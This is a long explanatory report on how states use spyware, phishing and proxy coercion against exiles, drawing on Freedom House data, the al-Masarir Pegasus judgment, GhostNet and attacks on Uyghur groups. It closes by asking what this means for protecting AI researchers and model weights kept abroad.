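# How states pursue exiled dissidents and technologists by digital means, and what this means for keeping AI researchers and model weights safe abroad

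## What is transnational repression, and why does it matter to technologists who leave?

Transnational repression is what a state does, directly or through proxies, to silence or punish people who live outside its borders. The origin state is the one they left, which now pursues them, and the host state is the one where they now live. The practice is much older than the term, which Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit that has published global surveys of the practice since 2021, did much to popularize. Digital transnational repression is transnational repression that uses digital tools. *Digital Transnational Repression*, by Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates attacks on civil society, lists spyware, phishing, surveillance, online harassment, disinformation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

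International law has no codified definition of transnational repression, as the Human Rights Foundation's *Protecting EU-Based Youth Activists and Diaspora Communities from China's Transnational Repression* (2026) notes, and working definitions differ on who can be a victim. The UN human rights office, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026), describes it as acts meant to deter, silence or punish "dissent, criticism or human rights advocacy". Freedom House wants governments to adopt a definition that requires a national connection between the victim and the origin state. The European Parliament's resolution *Countering transnational repression* (June 2026) is broader in both the acts and the victims it covers. It includes acts by which a state advances its interests by coercing, controlling or harming people abroad, even if those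 people have no tie to the state and are targeted for helping victims.

The wording matters for technologists. Suppose a machine-learning engineer emigrates, joins a foreign laboratory and never says anything political, but her former government threatens her parents to make her come home with what she knows. The UN wording does not clearly cover her, because she has not dissented from anything, but the Parliament's wording does, and it would probably also cover a foreign colleague who helped her.

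### Why a state pursues people who have left

The Congressional Research Service describes an "illiberal paradox" in which many authoritarian governments depend on emigration, for instance for the money that emigrants send home, but the same emigrants can still organise politically in ways that threaten the government.

Some exiles build rival institutions. In July 2025 Hong Kong's police announced that they wanted 19 people over the "Hong Kong Parliament", a body set up outside the territory. Other exiles publish, and the internet lets them reach the people the government most wants to keep from hearing them. Exiles also gather evidence of abuses, which can support prosecutions and sanctions. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*, a 2026 overview from a global civil society alliance, gives the example of Justicia 11J, a group in Mexico that documents abuses in Cuba because people still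 on the island can no longer do so safely.

People who leave also take knowledge with them. Freedom House's database has a "former insider" category for ex-officials, major business figures and high-ranking defectors who fell out with the authorities. It has no category for engineers or scientists, so it can't be used to count how often states pursue people for their technical skills.

Gerhard Conrad, a former German intelligence officer, told the public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that the main message to dissidents is that they are safe nowhere. On that view, a government needs only to reach a few exiles and let the rest hear of it.

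### The methods, from surveillance to killing

Arranged roughly by physical force, the main methods are these:

- The state watches an exile through informers, social media or commercial spyware, which is phone-hacking software, such as Pegasus, that private firms sell to governments.
- In phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to trick the exile into giving up a password or access to an account.
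- Online harassers threaten the exile, spread smears or publish a home address.
- In coercion by proxy, officials threaten or punish relatives and colleagues who stayed behind.
- The origin state cancels a passport, withholds consular services or revokes citizenship, which can leave the exile unable to travel.
- Prosecutors try the exile in absentia, police offer a bounty, or false money-laundering allegations prompt a bank to close the exile's account.
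- Police in the host state detain the exile at the origin state's request, sometimes because of a notice sent through Interpol, the international police organisation.
- The host state deports the exile, in violation of due process, to a country where persecution is likely.
- Attackers beat or stab the exile.
- In a rendition, agents or cooperative local police return the exile by force, with no legal process or only a pretence of one.
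- Agents or hired criminals kill the exile.

States often use less severe forms of repression to prepare for more severe ones. Schenkkan (2025) notes in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* that origin states use the information they collect digitally to locate people and then target them for violence. An exile who finds spyware on a phone therefore has to worry about physical safety as well as the privacy of their messages.

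### How much of it there is

*Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), Freedom House's latest survey, recorded 126 new incidents of transnational repression in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's, have taken part since 2014. The survey's press release, *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025*, reports that 30 governments were active in 2025 and that the incidents since 2014 took place in 107 host countries. Using the same data, the Congressional Research Service attributes 319 incidents to China, 160 to Turkey, 100 to Russia and 94 to Tajikistan; ten governments account for over 70 percent of incidents.

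These counts cover only "direct, physical" incidents, which Freedom House's *Transnational Repression* (2022) limits to killings and attempted killings, assaults, detentions, renditions, unlawful deportations and unexplained disappearances. A detention counts only if it lasts more than 12 hours and the origin government asked for it. Coders then rate from 0 to 3 how confident they are that the origin state was responsible, giving one point each for a known campaign against the person or their group, a clear political motive, and a clear mechanism by which the state could have acted. This standard for attribution is somewhat looser than the rules on which acts count, because none of the three points requires proof that an official gave an order.

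Spyware, digital threats and coercion by proxy appear only in a separate table, which records whether each government uses them. The count of 1,375 would not include an exile whose phone the state has read for a year and whose brother the police at home question every month. Freedom House (2021) called the physical cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and said these everyday tactics were much more widespread. The US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment found that at least 74 countries had contracted with private firms for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. That is 20 more than the number of governments in Freedom House's physical count, a hint of the difference in scale, though buying spyware is not evidence of using it on exiles.

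The totals are also a poor guide to the trend, because they run from 2014 and are almost bound to grow with each edition, as Schenkkan observes the numbers of origin states, host states and incidents have. The difference between editions is more informative. Freedom House had recorded 735 incidents for 2014 to 2021 and, it reported in February 2025, 1,219 for 2014 to 2024, an increase of about 161 a year over those three years. The latest edition added 156, of which 126 happened in 2025; the other 30 are presumably older cases that came to light late. The database grew faster after 2021 than before, when it averaged about 92 incidents a year, but the pace has since been roughly flat. Part of the earlier jump may reflect better reporting, since journalists and human rights groups now know what to look for.

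Nobody knows the true number, even for physical attacks. The European Parliament explains that many victims stay silent because they fear reprisals against their families, because life under an authoritarian government taught them to distrust the police, or because they expect the police to do nothing. Spyware victims may not know they have anything to report, since they have no reason to look for an infection that works properly. Deutschlandfunk notes that when a government hires criminals or other intermediaries, it is often impossible to prove that a state was behind the act. Host states have not done much to improve what is known. Germany's interior ministry conceded in 2026 that the country had no central office where victims could report such cases and could not yet analyse the relevant offences automatically.

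### Whether exile is still a safe exit

Schenkkan, a former research director at Freedom House, argues that more states can now reach more exiles, in more countries, at lower cost than ever. He gives four causes. First, governments rarely face consequences for acting abroad, partly because power has shifted away from the states most likely to object and partly, he adds, because the United States and Israel have openly used assassination or kidnapping abroad themselves. Second, digital technology has made exiles' speech matter more at home and exiles themselves easier to watch. Third, commercial suppliers have brought prices down. Fourth, more people are migrating, which creates more potential targets, while many host states have made migration harder and more dangerous. He expects the problem to grow.

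The first of these causes is partly legal. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) summarises work by its researchers Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen, who find that immunity doctrines, the territorial limits of courts' jurisdiction and geopolitical interests hinder efforts to hold perpetrators to account. CIVICUS Lens goes further than Schenkkan and concludes that democracies "are no longer safe havens", chiefly because their immigration systems sometimes deport dissidents to the governments they fled.

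As a claim about physical danger this is too strong. Of the 126 incidents in 2025, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan place 69 in Southeast Asia and East Africa, where neighbouring governments help one another, against 14 in Europe and 10 in the Americas. They also find that democratic governments rarely if ever directly help foreign security services to pursue exiles. A dissident in Bangkok or Nairobi runs a very different risk from one in Paris, even if the one in Paris sometimes needs a police guard. (The figures are not rates: nobody has a good count of how many exiles live in each place.)

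An exile's location offers much less protection against digital methods. A phishing message reaches Paris as easily as Nairobi, and a parent in the origin country is equally exposed wherever the child has gone. Moving to a democracy still gives exiles considerable protection from abduction and murder, but not much from surveillance or threats to family.

### The origin states' reply

Governments accused of transnational repression say they are enforcing the law against fugitives. Hong Kong has set out the legal case most fully. In July 2023, after Hong Kong police listed eight people overseas as wanted under the territory's National Security Law, its Department of Justice defended the law's reach in *The jurisdiction of Hong Kong National Security Law accords with international norms*. It cited three principles. The territorial principle lets a state punish an offence if the act or its consequence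 occurs on its soil. The personality principle lets it hold its citizens and residents to its law wherever they are. The protective principle lets it criminalise what foreigners do abroad if they endanger its security or vital interests. The department listed American, British, Australian, Canadian and German statutes that rest on the same principles, and called criticism of the law's reach a double standard.

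Beijing takes the same position. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 11, 2025*, China's foreign ministry called the Hong Kong warrants "lawful, justified, and necessary" and accused an unnamed country of itself abusing "long-arm jurisdiction". Two years earlier, after an American court convicted people who had pressed Chinese nationals to go home and face charges, the ministry called the return of fugitives a "just cause", according to *US slanders China's pursual of fugitives and stolen goods* in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

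Part of this argument is sound. Many states legislate for conduct abroad, and some of the people China pursues may really have stolen money. But the department claims only prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make laws about acts committed elsewhere. That power does not include sending agents into another country, and nothing in the three principles permits hacking a phone there or jailing a suspect's father. *HRN statement on Hong Kong Extraterritorial Arrest Warrants* (2023), from the Japanese rights group Human Rights Now, points out that abducting someone on foreign territory violates the ban on arbitrary arrest in both treaty and customary law. Laura Harth of Safeguard Defenders, a group in Spain that tracks China's forced returns, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, in *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate*,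 that such operations are illegal whoever the target is, which would include real criminals.

The comparison with Western statutes also leaves out what the law forbids. The Hong Kong government's *Govt condemns G7 remarks* (2025) insists that the 19 people linked to the "Hong Kong Parliament" are not wanted for exercising free expression. But the government's *HKSAR Government disapproves of and opposes untrue and biased remarks by UK* lists promoting "self-determination" and issuing a constitution as part of the alleged subversion, alongside overthrowing state power by unlawful means. Most democracies would treat the first two as ordinary politics. In the same statement, the government promises to pursue offenders "regardless of the distance".

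### The offshore reserve

These laws and methods bear on a more speculative idea, an offshore reserve of AI researchers, model weights and computing hardware kept outside the territory of an entrenched regime. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. An entrenched regime is a government that has made itself very hard to remove, here partly by using AI to watch and police its population. The case for a reserve is that the regime would control the laboratories, chips and engineers at home, so opponents there could not build rival systems, but people and models already abroad could later help to undo its control. Researchers from that country would be exiles in every sense used above. They would have left a government that regarded their work as a threat, many would have family within its reach, and under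 a law like Hong Kong's their daily work could count as subversion. Such a law could also cover colleagues of other nationalities, since the protective principle applies to foreigners. The regime could also gain a great deal by copying the weights, even if it never silenced anyone, a motive it seldom has for targeting journalists or campaigners.

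## How does spyware reach an exile's phone, and what does it give the state?

One of the fullest public accounts of a spyware attack on an exile comes from an English court. In June 2018 Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, clicked on links in text messages that looked like news and delivery alerts. The links installed Pegasus spyware on his two iPhones. The High Court judge in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Saini, 2026) held the Saudi state responsible and ordered it to pay al-Masarir more than £3 million. Saini's description of Pegasus draws mainly on a leaked product booklet from its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, and on the evidence of Bill Marczak, a Citizen Lab researcher who published his first analysis of Pegasus in 2016.

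### From choosing a target to infecting a phone

Saudi representatives met NSO several times in 2017 and bought Pegasus around that summer. The government has never said whom it used Pegasus on, but al-Masarir was an obvious target. One of his YouTube channels, where he mocked the royal family, had about 230 million views, and most of its viewers lived in Saudi Arabia.

By then he had already faced cruder pressure, which Saini also attributed to the Saudi state or its agents. Someone filed about 10,000 complaints against his Twitter account in a single day. Hackers took over his Facebook account and filled his website with praise for the royal family. A Saudi prince phoned him to say "we will get you here in our ways". Two men came to London to give him a human rights award, and one later admitted that the award was fake and that a Saudi government representative was behind the approach.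 Pegasus could collect far more information from him than the fake award had, without anyone having to meet him.

The June 2018 text messages offered a free subscription to a newspaper's text service, announced a DHL parcel and carried a headline about Saudi counterterrorism. Other people received more personal lures, which Marczak described in evidence at an earlier stage of the same lawsuit, *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2022). One message asked an Amnesty International employee to cover a demonstration for Saudi detainees outside the embassy in Washington. Ben Hubbard of the New York Times, who was writing a book about the Saudi crown prince, got a link under the words "Ben Hubbard and the story of the Saudi Royal Family". Activists and journalists receive genuine messages like these all the time and could hardly do their work if they ignored them.

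When someone taps such a link, the phone contacts a Pegasus server through a chain of proxy computers that hide the server's location. The server sends back disguised code that installs the spyware without any visible sign. The spyware then breaks into the core of the phone's operating system, switches off some security features and blocks system updates, which might interfere with it.

A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, so caution about links doesn't help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports that one such attack, through Apple's iMessage, infected the phone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement with Pegasus. Citizen Lab found signs of infection from December 2025 and January 2026. It believes Apple had fixed the flaw in a version of iOS released in April 2025, so the phone's software was presumably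 many months out of date.

Some infections end quickly. The version of Pegasus that Saini described survives a restart, but in May 2024 a restart removed Predator, a rival product from a group of companies called Intellexa, from the iPhone of Teixeira Cândido, a journalist in Angola. Amnesty International investigated the case, and The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Finds Cellebrite Tool Used on Kenyan Activist’s Phone* (2026) reports that Predator was on the phone for less than a day. That may still have been long enough to copy whatever was on it. The attackers sent him 11 more links over the next six weeks, apparently without success because he didn't open them.

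Police who physically have the phone can use forensic tools instead. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Kenyan authorities used a product of the Israeli company Cellebrite on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, a pro-democracy activist, after they arrested him in July 2025. When he got the phone back in September, it no longer required a password. Police mostly can't use this method on an exile abroad, but they can use it on the phones of relatives and friends at home, which contain their conversations with the exile.

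### What the operator can read, hear and locate

Once installed, Pegasus copies everything stored on the phone and sends it to the customer, then keeps sending new data as it arrives. On the operator's command, it can also track the phone's location, record calls, fetch particular files, switch on the microphone, take photographs and capture the screen. The operator can later remove the program remotely. NSO designed it to leave no trace on the phone, while the copied data stays on the customer's servers.

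Encrypted messaging does not stop spyware from reading messages or listening to calls. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so the telephone company, the app's provider and anyone tapping the connection cannot read it. But the recipient's phone must display the message in plain form, and someone who controls the phone can read it there. The microphone likewise picks up a speaker's voice before any app encrypts the call. Encryption remains useful against a state that can only watch the network, which is presumably one reason governments pay for access to the phone itself.

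Spyware on an exile's phone also exposes the people the exile talks to. The operator gets both sides of every conversation, including messages from people who still live under the origin state and never received a suspicious link. After the Serbian infection, Citizen Lab advised that family members and collaborators of anyone who gets a warning should have their own phones checked.

In a BBC interview published in Spanish as *Me burlé en YouTube del líder saudita* (La Opinión, 2026), al-Masarir said he kept seeing the same faces in different parts of London. Supporters of the Saudi government stopped him in the street and filmed him, he said, and he could not understand how they always knew where he was. No evidence directly shows that these people had data from his phone, but Pegasus could have supplied it.

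### How researchers find an infection and name the customer

Spyware is usually found only when someone has a reason to look for it. Al-Masarir had noticed that his phones were slow and their batteries ran down quickly, but many old phones do that. The breakthrough came in November 2018, when a Forbes journalist sent Marczak a photograph of one of the text messages and Marczak recognised the web address in it. In Serbia, the student had received a threat notification from Apple, one of at least 14 that the SHARE Foundation, a group working with Citizen Lab, documented among activists there. Such a notification is a warning that someone has targeted the phone, and Citizen Lab advises recipients to presume the phone is infected until an expert has examined it.

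Marczak recognised the address because he had been mapping Pegasus servers for two years. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious links. Marczak opened them under controlled conditions, recorded how the server behind them responded, and then found 237 internet addresses that gave the same distinctive response. Some pointed to domain names registered in NSO's name, which tied the whole set to the company. After he published his findings, a new set of servers appeared, and by 2018 he had identified 1,091 of them.

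These were proxies, and each passed data to a command server that a Pegasus customer controlled. Marczak sorted them by command server into 36 groups and treated each group as one government customer, or "operator". To try to work out which government it was, he looked at who had received the group's links, which country's news sites or companies its domain names imitated, and where infected phones seemed to be.

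Marczak got this last clue through DNS cache probing. To contact a server by name, a phone must first look up the server's numerical address, usually through its internet provider, whose computers store recent answers for a while. If a provider had recently stored the address of a Pegasus command server, he could tell that some device on its network had looked it up. Two providers in Quebec had stored such addresses at times that matched the movements of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada whose phone turned out to be infected.

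Marczak named one group KINGDOM. Its domain names included kingdom-news and arabnews365, and it was the only group where probing showed likely infections inside Saudi Arabia. All three text messages al-Masarir received led to KINGDOM's servers, and one was almost identical to a message Abdulaziz received the same day.

It is very hard to dispute that the messages came from Pegasus servers, since Marczak had matched the servers' behaviour and some of their registrations to NSO. The evidence that the spyware got onto al-Masarir's phones is less direct. Neither phone could install a system update, which is a known effect of Pegasus, and on each phone one of the messages was marked as read. Devices on British Telecom's network were also contacting KINGDOM's command servers in late July 2018 and again from 23 August to 18 September, and al-Masarir's phones used a British Telecom connection. But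 updates fail for other reasons, people can read a message without tapping the link, and the devices could have belonged to other British Telecom customers. Marczak wrote that the technical evidence was "consistent with" an infection. Knowles thought that it proved one on the balance of probabilities, which seems right because several independent signs suggested it.

Newer cases can offer better traces. In Cândido's case, Amnesty's investigators could date when the malicious link arrived, when the spyware was installed the next day, and when the infection ended. *'I Literally Felt Naked'*, an article by the Committee to Protect Journalists, makes clear that they could not say who had ordered it. A forensic examination of a phone can thus identify the spyware product beyond serious doubt without showing which customer used it.

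Marczak had high confidence that KINGDOM was Saudi Arabia, and the domain names were only part of his evidence. NSO sells only to governments, the Saudi government had bought Pegasus in 2017, and all six of KINGDOM's publicly known targets had a clear connection with the country. He also knew of no other Pegasus customer that had targeted anyone with clear Saudi links in 2017 or 2018. He had only medium confidence that Saudi Arabia was behind a later group, MONARCHY, because just two of its targets were known, only one of them had clear Saudi links, and the group might have belonged to the United Arab Emirates.

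Saudi Arabia's lawyers disputed this reasoning in 2022, though they offered no computer expert of their own. They argued that the domain names could fit any of the Middle East's eight Arab monarchies, that two of the six targets, the New York Times journalist and the Amnesty employee, might have interested other governments, and that different customers might have shared the same websites. Knowles accepted that these might be sound points for a trial but found the idea of shared websites speculative, since Marczak had shown that KINGDOM's proxies all connected to one command server.

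The lawyers might have pressed harder on how researchers learn of targets, which is mainly when activists and journalists come forward. Researchers would be unlikely to hear of a drug trafficker or a Qatari diplomat on KINGDOM's list, so a list of known targets with only Saudi connections is weaker evidence than it looks. However, two of the six cases, Hubbard's and that of an unnamed Saudi activist, became public only after Marczak had given his first statement to the court, and both fitted his attribution.

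### Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia

Al-Masarir has lived in England since 2003, and the United Kingdom granted him asylum in October 2018. In 2019, he sued over the hacking and over an assault in Knightsbridge, central London, on 31 August 2018.

Saudi Arabia first argued that English courts could not hear the case. The State Immunity Act 1978 bars most claims against foreign states but makes an exception for injury "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom", and al-Masarir said that the hacking had injured his mental health. The Saudi lawyers replied that every part of the wrong had to happen in Britain, whereas spyware can be operated from anywhere. American precedent supported them. A man named Kidane had said that Ethiopia infected his computer in the United States with spyware, and a US court refused to hear his claim because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. Knowles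 found that the British Act was worded differently, since it required only "an act" in the country, and in August 2022 he rejected the claim of immunity. Saudi Arabia got permission to appeal but did not provide the security for costs that the Court of Appeal demanded, so it lost the appeal in late 2023 without a hearing on the law.

The UK Supreme Court settled the law only in July 2026, in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Two Bahraini activists in Britain, Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, alleged that Bahrain had infected their computers with spyware from about September 2011. The judges decided by three votes to two that someone who hacks a computer in Britain from abroad acts in Britain. The majority compared such hacking to a foreign state causing an explosion with a remotely controlled drone. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that an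 agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, with only the effects occurring in Britain. He found no instance of a state denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory. If he is right about that, exiles in other countries can't assume that courts there will follow the ruling. The judges worked from assumed facts, so the two men still have to prove that Bahrain hacked them.

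The evidence about the assault is weaker than the evidence about the phones. Al-Masarir said two men followed him from a café, and one demanded to know who he was to talk about the Saudi royal family and punched him in the face. He said they called him a "slave of Qatar" and told him they would teach him a lesson, and that one of them wore an earpiece. The Saudi embassy said through its solicitor that the men were Saudi students in London for a careers fair who had overheard him insulting the monarchy and acted out of patriotism.

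Knowles watched video of the fight repeatedly. He could not make out an earpiece, noted that al-Masarir "was not entirely passive" and thought al-Masarir had probably exaggerated. But Knowles found it implausible that passers-by would have overheard a private conversation on a busy street. The embassy had given two accounts of how it learned of the incident. In one, the men came forward themselves, and in the other, their mother asked for help. None of them gave a statement. Someone had infected al-Masarir's phones two months earlier, and the assault fell within the period when devices on his provider's network were contacting KINGDOM. Knowles concluded from this circumstantial evidence that Saudi Arabia was probably responsible. Saini later agreed and treated the earpiece as a fact.

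Saudi Arabia took no part in the case after December 2023. Only al-Masarir's side appeared at a hearing on 20 January 2026, and six days later Saini gave summary judgment, which meant that he saw no real prospect of a successful defence. He reasoned that Saudi Arabia could hardly complain if a court drew inferences against it for refusing to engage, but he still examined the evidence himself rather than simply accepting everything al-Masarir said. Nobody has cross-examined Marczak on this evidence at a trial. He did withstand two days of questioning about Pegasus in an English family case concerning the ruler of Dubai, where the judge thought him an impressive witness. The finding that Saudi Arabia hacked al-Masarir is well supported but has never faced a serious technical challenge.

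The award was £3,025,662.83. About 95 percent of it, £2,880,179.08, was for past and future lost earnings, because al-Masarir had made a good living from advertisements on his videos and can no longer work. He received £100,000 for psychiatric injury and £500 for the physical injury. The rest covered interest, medical costs and travel to treatment. An exile who earned an ordinary salary, or who kept working, could expect a much smaller sum for the same intrusion.

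In The Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* (2026), its director, Ron Deibert, welcomed the ruling as a route to justice that victims had long lacked. But al-Masarir may not receive any money. By the time of the judgment, Saudi Arabia had ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 towards his costs, and Saini expected that al-Masarir would have to enforce the award in another country. In Leigh Day's *High Court rules that Kingdom of Saudi Arabia should compensate* (2026), his lawyers said they hoped the kingdom would pay promptly. Soon afterwards, the BBC reported that it was uncertain whether the kingdom would pay, according to a summary in The Indian Express' *YouTube satirist mocked Saudi Royals*. There seems to have been no public report of payment since.

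By early 2026, al-Masarir had not posted a video for three years. He rarely leaves home and avoids central London. A psychiatrist told the court that learning of the spyware would probably have brought back his depression even without the assault, and that it made the threats he received feel much more real. A state can therefore gain from an infection twice, first from the information it collects while the victim is unaware, and later from the victim's fear on finding out. Cândido told the Committee to Protect Journalists that he felt as if a stranger had stripped him in public. Galina Timchenko, a Russian editor targeted with Pegasus, also said she felt naked.

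### Other exiles in Britain and the newest cases

Al-Masarir was not the only Saudi exile in Britain whom KINGDOM targeted. Yahya Assiri, a former member of the Saudi air force who founded the human rights group ALQST in London, has also sued over the hacking of his phone between 2018 and 2020. Uddin's *England's High Court orders Saudi Arabia to pay £3m to dissident* reports that Assiri offered to drop the lawsuit if Saudi Arabia released prisoners of conscience, but the authorities preferred to go to court. Someone also tried to hack Madawi al-Rasheed, a British-Saudi academic at the London School of Economics. She wrote that she had spent more than half her life writing, researching and teaching, and that this work is a crime in Saudi Arabia. Her case is relevant to researchers who do not think of themselves as activists.

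Other Gulf governments seem to have used Pegasus in Britain too. In the family case, the court found that the ruler of Dubai had authorised its use against the mother of his children and people around her. Marczak thought there was strong evidence that Pegasus had infected three of the phones, and thought it had probably infected three more. Uddin reports that a 2021 investigation named the United Arab Emirates as the government mainly responsible for selecting hundreds of British numbers. He describes these phones as hacked, but a number's presence on a list of people of interest doesn't by itself show that the phone was infected.

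The latest confirmed infections are mostly of people in their own countries. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reported on 2 September that the Serbian student's case was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed forensically. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student movement, was also hacked in 2026. Neither was an exile, but their cases are evidence that Pegasus was still being used against government critics eight years after al-Masarir's infection, and the technique that infected the student would also work on a phone in another country.

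### The vendors' defence

Spyware companies typically say they sell to governments to help them track terrorists and organised criminals. NSO has repeatedly said it sells only to state bodies. Shalev Hulio, then its chief executive, told an Israeli news site in 2019 that he would neither confirm nor deny that Saudi Arabia was a client. After a leak of Intellexa material in December 2025, a lawyer for the company's founder, Tal Dilian, argued that vendors have responsibilities before a sale but that governments "bear full responsibility for their use after purchase". Cellebrite says its tools access data only under due legal process or with consent.

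Spyware customers don't target only criminals and terrorists. KINGDOM's six known targets were two satirists, two other Saudi activists, a journalist and an employee of Amnesty International. Known targets in Serbia include a university rector. We can't tell from these cases what share of all use is abusive, because a government that lawfully monitors a terrorist has no reason to disclose it and researchers at Citizen Lab aren't looking for such cases. It's possible that most uses of Pegasus are against real criminals, but that is little comfort to an exile.

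The restriction also depends on who decides what terrorism is. In March 2017 the governor of a Saudi province named al-Masarir in a speech among "foolish criminals who belong to terrorist organizations abroad". If a vendor accepts its customer's word, a state can call a comedian a terrorist and hack him while formally keeping to a contract that permits use only against terrorists. A promise about permitted targets would protect exiles only if the vendor checked the targets itself.

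Vendors may be able to do more of this checking than they admit. When Hulio denied that any NSO product had targeted the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, he said NSO had carried out "a thorough inspection" of all its clients. If that is true, NSO has some way to find out after a sale whom its customers have targeted. According to CPJ, the Intellexa leak suggested that the company's staff could access parts of their clients' Predator systems and see data from the people under surveillance. NSO's own conduct is also in dispute. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it was asking a US court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts against WhatsApp users, according to Arab News' *Meta to take legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). An earlier injunction had barred NSO from ever targeting those users again.

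## How do states break into exile organisations?

Most attempts to break into exile organisations rely on phishing rather than advanced spyware such as Pegasus. Phishing was already working in 2008, when the Dalai Lama's private office in Dharamsala, India, let researchers check its computers.

### GhostNet

The researchers came from the Information Warfare Monitor, a joint project of Citizen Lab and the SecDev Group, a Canadian consultancy. They recorded the internet traffic of one of the office's 23 computers and found it exchanging data with servers the attackers controlled. They also found infections at the Tibetan government-in-exile, at Tibetan missions in London and New York, and at a Tibetan nonprofit. The attackers had left the control panels of four servers unsecured, so the researchers could watch them work and read their list of victims. Information Warfare Monitor's *Tracking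 GhostNet* (2009) counted at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. Close to 30 percent were in places of obvious interest to a spy, such as foreign ministries, embassies and newsrooms.

One email from July 2008 seemed to come from a Free Tibet campaign address and carried a Word document about an identity booklet for Tibetans in exile. The document exploited a flaw in Word to install a hidden program, and only 11 of 34 antivirus products recognised it as dangerous. Such programs gave the attackers almost complete control of a computer, including its microphone and webcam. The infected documents usually opened as normal, so victims had no reason to suspect anything.

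The attackers then searched infected computers for contacts and files to use in the next round of emails. A Tibetan activist might receive a genuine document that appeared to come from someone they knew, in a conversation already under way. The researchers thought some embassies and ministries might have ended up on the list by accident, because someone there had corresponded with an earlier victim.

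One compromised member exposes a whole network because the attacker can read what other people have sent the victim, as with an infected phone, and can then write to them from an address they trust. The Dalai Lama's office arranged his meetings with world leaders and coordinated talks with Beijing, so one careless employee there could expose the messages of even a careful diplomat.

The attackers worked from commercial internet accounts on the Chinese island of Hainan, but the researchers declined to blame the Chinese state because China had about 300 million internet users at the time and nationalist hackers often acted on their own. They said GhostNet proved that simple malware could give someone a "low-cost intelligence capability".

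### The doctored text editor

The World Uyghur Congress, based in Munich, represents more than 30 groups of exiled Uyghurs, a Turkic people from Xinjiang in north-western China. On 5 March 2025 Google began warning members of the Congress that government-backed attackers had targeted their accounts. Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025) reports that several senior members then received an email from someone posing as a contact at a partner organisation, who asked them to test Uyghur-language software. The email linked to an altered copy of UyghurEdit++, a real text editor and spell checker whose developer had worked with the Congress before.

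The bait was clever because many common word processors support Uyghur poorly, China restricts the language in Xinjiang's schools, and only a few people in the diaspora can write Uyghur-language software. A request to try some out would have seemed plausible and worth answering.

The altered editor installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider into a computer. It first sent the attackers the computer's name, user name, internet address and Windows version, probably to check that they had reached a real target. The attackers could then copy files and install more tools. Citizen Lab never obtained those tools, so the malware's full capabilities are unknown.

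Citizen Lab did not think the malware was especially advanced. It used no commercial spyware and no zero-day (a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about). The attackers had instead put their effort into studying the community. Someone had registered web addresses imitating the developer's user name as early as May 2024, ten months before the emails went out.

The attack seems to have failed, and *Digital repression*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes it that way. Gmail had put the message in the spam folder, where members noticed it only because Google's warning had made them look harder. But Citizen Lab found a second copy of the doctored editor in an online malware database, so other Uyghurs may have received it too. Citizen Lab did not conclusively attribute the attack, though the targets, methods and hosting companies all resembled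 those of earlier Chinese operations. Even a failed attack like this does some damage, because it gives people who need the software a reason to fear it.

The Congress also faces cruder methods. Before its October 2024 assembly in Sarajevo, someone posing as senior members emailed participants to say it was postponed. In April 2025 Swedish authorities detained a former spokesperson for the Congress on suspicion of spying on exiled Uyghurs for China. If the suspicion is correct, he was an insider misusing legitimate access, which email filters would not detect.

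### GLITTER CARP's fake login pages

An attacker who has someone's email password may not need to infect their computer. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, April 2026), a Citizen Lab investigation, describes two groups, GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP, that targeted email accounts directly. Citizen Lab uses "CARP" in its names for hackers linked to China.

In April 2025 Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a well-known Uyghur film director, who asked for his email address. He then received an email inviting him to preview a documentary. Tohti confirmed that the film company named in the link existed, then clicked. The page that opened asked for his Google password, and he closed it. Later he got a "Google security alert" about a suspicious login, but it was in Traditional Chinese characters, which he doesn't read. He contacted Citizen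 Lab.

GLITTER CARP's page looked just like Google's login page but sent whatever the visitor typed to the attackers. People expect to log in before they view a shared document, so the request doesn't seem strange. A code from an authenticator app offers only partial protection, because some of these pages can pass the code to the real site while it is still valid.

Many of the emails also contained a tracking pixel, an invisible image stored on the attackers' server. When the recipient opened the email, their device could fetch the image automatically, and the attackers would learn that the account was active and roughly where the reader was. Anyone who visited the server's website usually found a Spanish cocktail recipe copied from a real food blog.

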